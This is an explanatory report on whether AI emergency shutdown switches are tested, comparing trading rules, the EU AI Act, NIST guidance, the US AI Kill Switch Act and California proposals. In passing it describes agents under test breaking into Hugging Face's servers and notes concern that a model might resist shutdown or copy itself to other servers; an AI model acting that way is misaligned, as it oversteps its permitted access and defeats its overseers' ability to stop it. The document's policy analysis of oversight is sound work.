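The remaining explanation is that nothing in ordinary work prompts anyone to test the emergency shutdown. The best engineering evidence on rarely used code is about a decade old and comes from outside AI.

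Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of those, the software correctly signalled an error it should have survived, but its error-handling code made things worse. The team judged that simple tests of this code could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of the code contained little more than a programmer's note to come back to it.

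In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi and colleagues (2016) used news reports and public postmortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. They found that services with plenty of spare equipment still went down because a spare helps only if the service detects the failure, switches over correctly and the spare works. A failure at any of these steps is enough to cause an outage, and a stop path depends on a similar chain of steps.

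Neither team studied AI services or kill switches. Both started with failures, so their percentages don't measure how often emergency code works. Yuan and colleagues' sample, for example, left out every case in which error handling kept one of the five systems running. Their study does show that many serious faults in this kind of code were easy to find, and that the developers of mature, heavily used software had not found them. A kill switch in a two-year-old AI product has probably had less scrutiny than that software has.

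### Do companies lack tests, or the authority to stop?

Another possible explanation is that companies mainly lack a rule for who may stop the system and on what evidence. If so, testing the switch more often would achieve little. Knight Capital's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's staff had the chance two weeks earlier to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but decided not to.

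Perez's figures seem to support this view, since the missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of 632 cases. But a company needs no new law to turn off its own chatbot, and many of those cases concern a different kind of authority. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts heard challenges to it but did not halt its use, and neither did anyone else. The missing element was an institution able to review the software and withdraw it.

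The count of 506 also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and other harmful content that spreads through online platforms. He counted these cases as legal gaps because he thought they mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that a reader who puts more weight on the difficulty of filtering such content in advance would call many of them technical. Moving 190 cases from the legal group to the technical group would make the two equal, at 316 each.

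The result is the opposite for agents. According to Perez, the missing element was usually technical when the system acted autonomously or the harm was physical. Stops were still more likely for more autonomous systems. Someone or something stopped 32% of the 120 agentic systems, compared with 18% of the 883 systems with no autonomy. At the same level of autonomy, a stop was about half as likely for a physical harm as for an economic one. Most of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, as with vehicles and robots, so they may be a poor guide to an agent that pays invoices.

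In 340 incidents, a usable stop existed but nobody used it, which is better evidence for the rival explanation. These incidents outnumber the cases of missing technology by almost three to one. Perez warns that unused and absent stops are sometimes hard to tell apart, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But unused stops would be rare only if a great many incidents had been misclassified.

ISACA's poll also gives the explanation some support. On either reading of the 20% figure, the respondents who may have no process outnumber those whose organisation has one but doesn't regularly test it. A company without a process has to decide who can stop what before it makes sense to drill the whole path. Even the leading developers had published little on this by early October. Perez found that none of the safety frameworks he examined from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provided for halting a model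 already running. Companies may have unpublished internal procedures, and OpenAI has since announced Control Room.

But authority alone is not enough, as one of Perez's examples from outside AI shows. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Beside the escalator was a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press, but passengers went past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Most of the people there had probably never thought about pressing the button, and a drill gives staff a chance to think about it before an emergency.

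Missing authority and missing tests are hard to separate in practice, because an organisation that never holds a drill is unlikely to notice that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown. A company can check both the authority and the control in one evening by raising a realistic alarm and asking the person on call to stop a single test server. The company needs a decision rule if that person phones three managers and none of them will give an answer, and it needs an engineer to fix the shutdown control if the decision takes two minutes but the server is still running half an hour later.

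## What do laws and regulators require?

A law on emergency shutdowns can impose three duties: to have a switch, to test it, and to let an outsider check that it works. Rules for AI mostly require only the switch. Securities regulators have dealt with runaway software for longer, and their rules go further.

### Securities trading

In the EU, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client sent each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. The duty does not extend to completed trades.

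The regulation also requires rate limits. Firms must cap the number of messages they send to an exchange and count how often a trading strategy repeats itself. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar rule for AI services could stop an agent stuck in a loop.

Every year the firm must assess its own systems and write a validation report. As part of this, it must test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest traffic of the previous six months. It must also test its business continuity arrangements yearly, including its policy for using the kill function and its method for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. These rules do require testing, though a firm could probably satisfy them by running the tests at a quiet time with its best engineers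 present.

Outsiders have a smaller role. The firm's own risk staff write the validation report, its internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. National regulators can demand details of the tests, but no outsider has to observe them. As a partial backstop, a companion regulation requires exchanges to have their own kill function, which they can use if a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders.

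The American rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes. It does not mention a kill switch. Brokers must review how well these controls work "no less frequently than annually", and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under this rule, although the firm had reviewed its controls the year before its losses. One case can't show how well other brokers comply, because regulators publish their findings mainly when something has gone wrong.

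### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording suits a controlled stop better than a sudden loss of power. After a postponement in 2026, the duties apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

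The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty requires regular shutdown drills. A provider could demonstrate a working stop button in 2027, and its customer could then leave it untested for years without clearly breaching Article 14.

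Outside checks before sale are also limited. Providers of most systems that are high-risk because of their use may assess their own compliance, while some biometric systems and regulated products need assessment by an independent body. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it is large or popular. The Act has separate rules for the models behind such chatbots, and these let the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could therefore order a company to shut down a model even if the company had never had to show that it could do so.

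In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organizations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and that staff know who is responsible for doing so. It also recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system. The national cyber agencies' advice on agents is also voluntary but more specific about drills.

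### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. They argue that no law requires developers of the most advanced systems to keep a working way to intervene in them, according to Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

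The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It covers only systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

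The bill's provision on throttling is weaker than its publicity suggests. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", but under the bill's text the department only has to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slower inference, less computing power, disabled capabilities or a return to an earlier version. The list closely resembles one from O'Brien and colleagues in 2023, and the bill calls it a "deployment-corrections framework". If the department considered these measures but decided not to require them, a company could comply without any emergency rate limits.

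The text does not require drills. The department might add that requirement in its rules, on the grounds that people cannot claim to maintain a switch they have never tried. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would be due within 180 days of enactment, up to three months after the mandatory rules.

The exemption for a "technical defect" could affect testing more than the fines do. A defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that finds a broken switch in a drill therefore has 30 days to repair it without penalty, which removes one reason to avoid drills. Read literally, though, the exemption also protects a company that never tests its switch, discovers the fault during an emergency and repairs it three weeks later. Protecting only companies with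 a recent drill on record would keep the incentive to test and exclude companies that never do.

Under the bill, Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no maximum time to stop. Fines could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

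After the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Such a check could find a forgotten copy like the one OpenAI overlooked in July, but it would happen only after the switch had been used in an emergency. Before an emergency, the department may investigate and subpoena documents, so it could ask for drill results but wouldn't have to. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws, and customers would probably never see the results.

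The published draft of the US AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its servers. The attack drew attention to the bill, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents the bill as a reaction to a recent incident with a rogue AI. The bill might not have covered the attack, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model that only its own staff could use. The definition of a covered incident also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test at the time. The department could reply that breaking into another company's servers is no longer structured testing, and it could widen the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems by rule. Still, the draft leaves room to argue about whether such an attack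 is covered, which is a weakness in a law meant for emergencies.

Two later federal proposals are also relevant to emergency stops. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog article for risk managers, three members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would add penalties for near misses and reportedly guarantee outside verifiers access inside AI companies. The article's summary mentions no requirement to run drills in either proposal.

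### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. An analysis by the California Assembly lists third-party auditing among the bill's other requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed obligations on companies that supply computing power. Those obligations would have given the state another way to intervene if a developer couldn't stop its own model.

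Several of the largest AI developers fiercely opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not require a shutdown switch.

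California Governor Newsom reopened the question on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agencies had to assess, among other ideas, a mandatory kill switch for frontier models, with its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis by an independent verification organization". This wording would cover all three duties, since ongoing verification requires someone to operate the switch. The order itself put no obligation on companies.

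The agencies responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its proposals would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to CalMatters. The state's shutdown power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves.

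*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives the most specific account of the testing. It reports that independent technical bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures, partly to make sure that a model can't resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Companies would have to prepare the procedures with their cloud providers, and the procedures would have to cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as users' access. The governor's summary does not mention periodic tests, so this detail needs to be checked against the report itself. If it is accurate, California's proposal comes closer than the federal bill to requiring a real drill.

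California's proposed emergency orders would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. If investigators also recorded how long each step took, every real shutdown would provide some of the same information as a drill.

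None of this is binding without new legislation. Lawmakers could start proposing bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on issues such as independent evaluation, but the statement that CalMatters quotes does not address the shutdown power.

Companies may face legal consequences even without such a law. In the week of the report's release, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports his allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The courts have not yet ruled on it. If the state won, companies would have a reason to keep records of successful drills even if no statute requires them.

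### Are companies' own claims enough?

Supporters of mandatory shutdown switches point out that outsiders mostly have to rely on companies' claims that their switches work. That applies to OpenAI's Control Room and to the kill switches that vendors sell for agents. Fining companies that have no switch would do little to fix this, because a company with an untested switch could believe in good faith that it complied.

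Outside checks help only if the checker is competent and willing to deliver bad news. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", which they hope will keep working with them. Under the state's report, as described by CalMatters, California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company could not choose the friendliest one.

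Having the state assign the auditor seems the more useful of these for testing a kill switch. An auditor chosen by the company might agree to watch a rehearsed shutdown at a convenient hour, while one that depended on the state for its next job could more easily insist on an unannounced test. Neither arrangement will be ready soon, because the September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 just to publish the application procedures and criteria for verification organisations.

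### What critics object to

A sudden shutdown can harm people who depend on the service. The federal bill requires Homeland Security to consider this risk for critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and any order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill also lets the department require a switch to a backup system or an earlier version. But nothing requires a hospital or bank to have a substitute ready, and the company may be notifying its users as it shuts the system down.

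A mistaken order could also keep a company offline for up to a week before the department has to reply. Under the bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. Long interruptions can happen under existing law too, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed. California's proposal addresses the objection somewhat better by requiring the least restrictive measure and an end to the order once the danger has passed.

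An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could take down a service used by millions of people. The federal bill avoids the worst version of this risk, a single government switch for every company. Anadolu Agency explains that each company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers.

The switch inside each company would remain a target, and the bill sets no security requirements for it. Nor does the bill explain how staff should check that an order is genuine. If a convincing message that appears to come from Homeland Security arrives at night, with fines of $20 million a day for disobedience, the person on call might shut down a healthy service for an impostor or waste an hour looking for someone who can confirm a genuine order. A company could practise for both cases with a forged order and a real test order agreed with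 the department, but the bill requires neither exercise.

Bureau of AI criticises the thresholds of "emergency" in California and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act as matters of judgment that nobody can measure. Some judgment is unavoidable, because a list of exact triggers would miss unforeseen dangers. But whoever has to decide needs examples of sufficient evidence, and the published summaries contain none.

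The AI Kill Switch Act is more precise in places. Unintended conduct counts as a covered incident if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But a "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, which includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that deletes a user's email against her instructions might qualify if it ran on a covered system. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over such a case, but the duty to report every covered incident within 15 days would remain, and a service with hundreds of millions of users could have a great many of them. Requiring a minimum level of actual or potential harm would make the definition easier to apply.

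The cost threshold may also become outdated. If cloud prices fell by 40%, a model that takes $150 million of computing to develop today would cost $90 million, and the law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as capable. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to update its definitions every year.

According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that models already installed on independent servers outside the company are hard to disable. Under the federal bill, the department would consider how developers release their models' weights when deciding which systems to cover. Even so, a mandatory shutdown switch is useful mainly for models that companies still host themselves.

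### The duties compared

The table covers only duties that concern emergency controls.

| Rule | Status | To have a switch | To exercise it | To let an outsider check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 (trading) | In force | Yes, for unexecuted orders | Yearly stress and continuity tests | Regulators can demand details of tests |
| US Rule 15c3-5 (trading) | In force | No switch named, but automatic limits on orders | Yearly review, which need not be a live test | Regulators can examine the firm |
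| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Tests before sale, no regular drill | Independent assessment for some systems only |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Regular assessments, no specific drill | Independent assessors or uninvolved colleagues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest providers | No | Required after an ordered shutdown |
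| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No separate drill duty | Third-party audits |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | No |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations only | Yes | Demonstration, with periodic tests according to Al Bayan | Independent verification |
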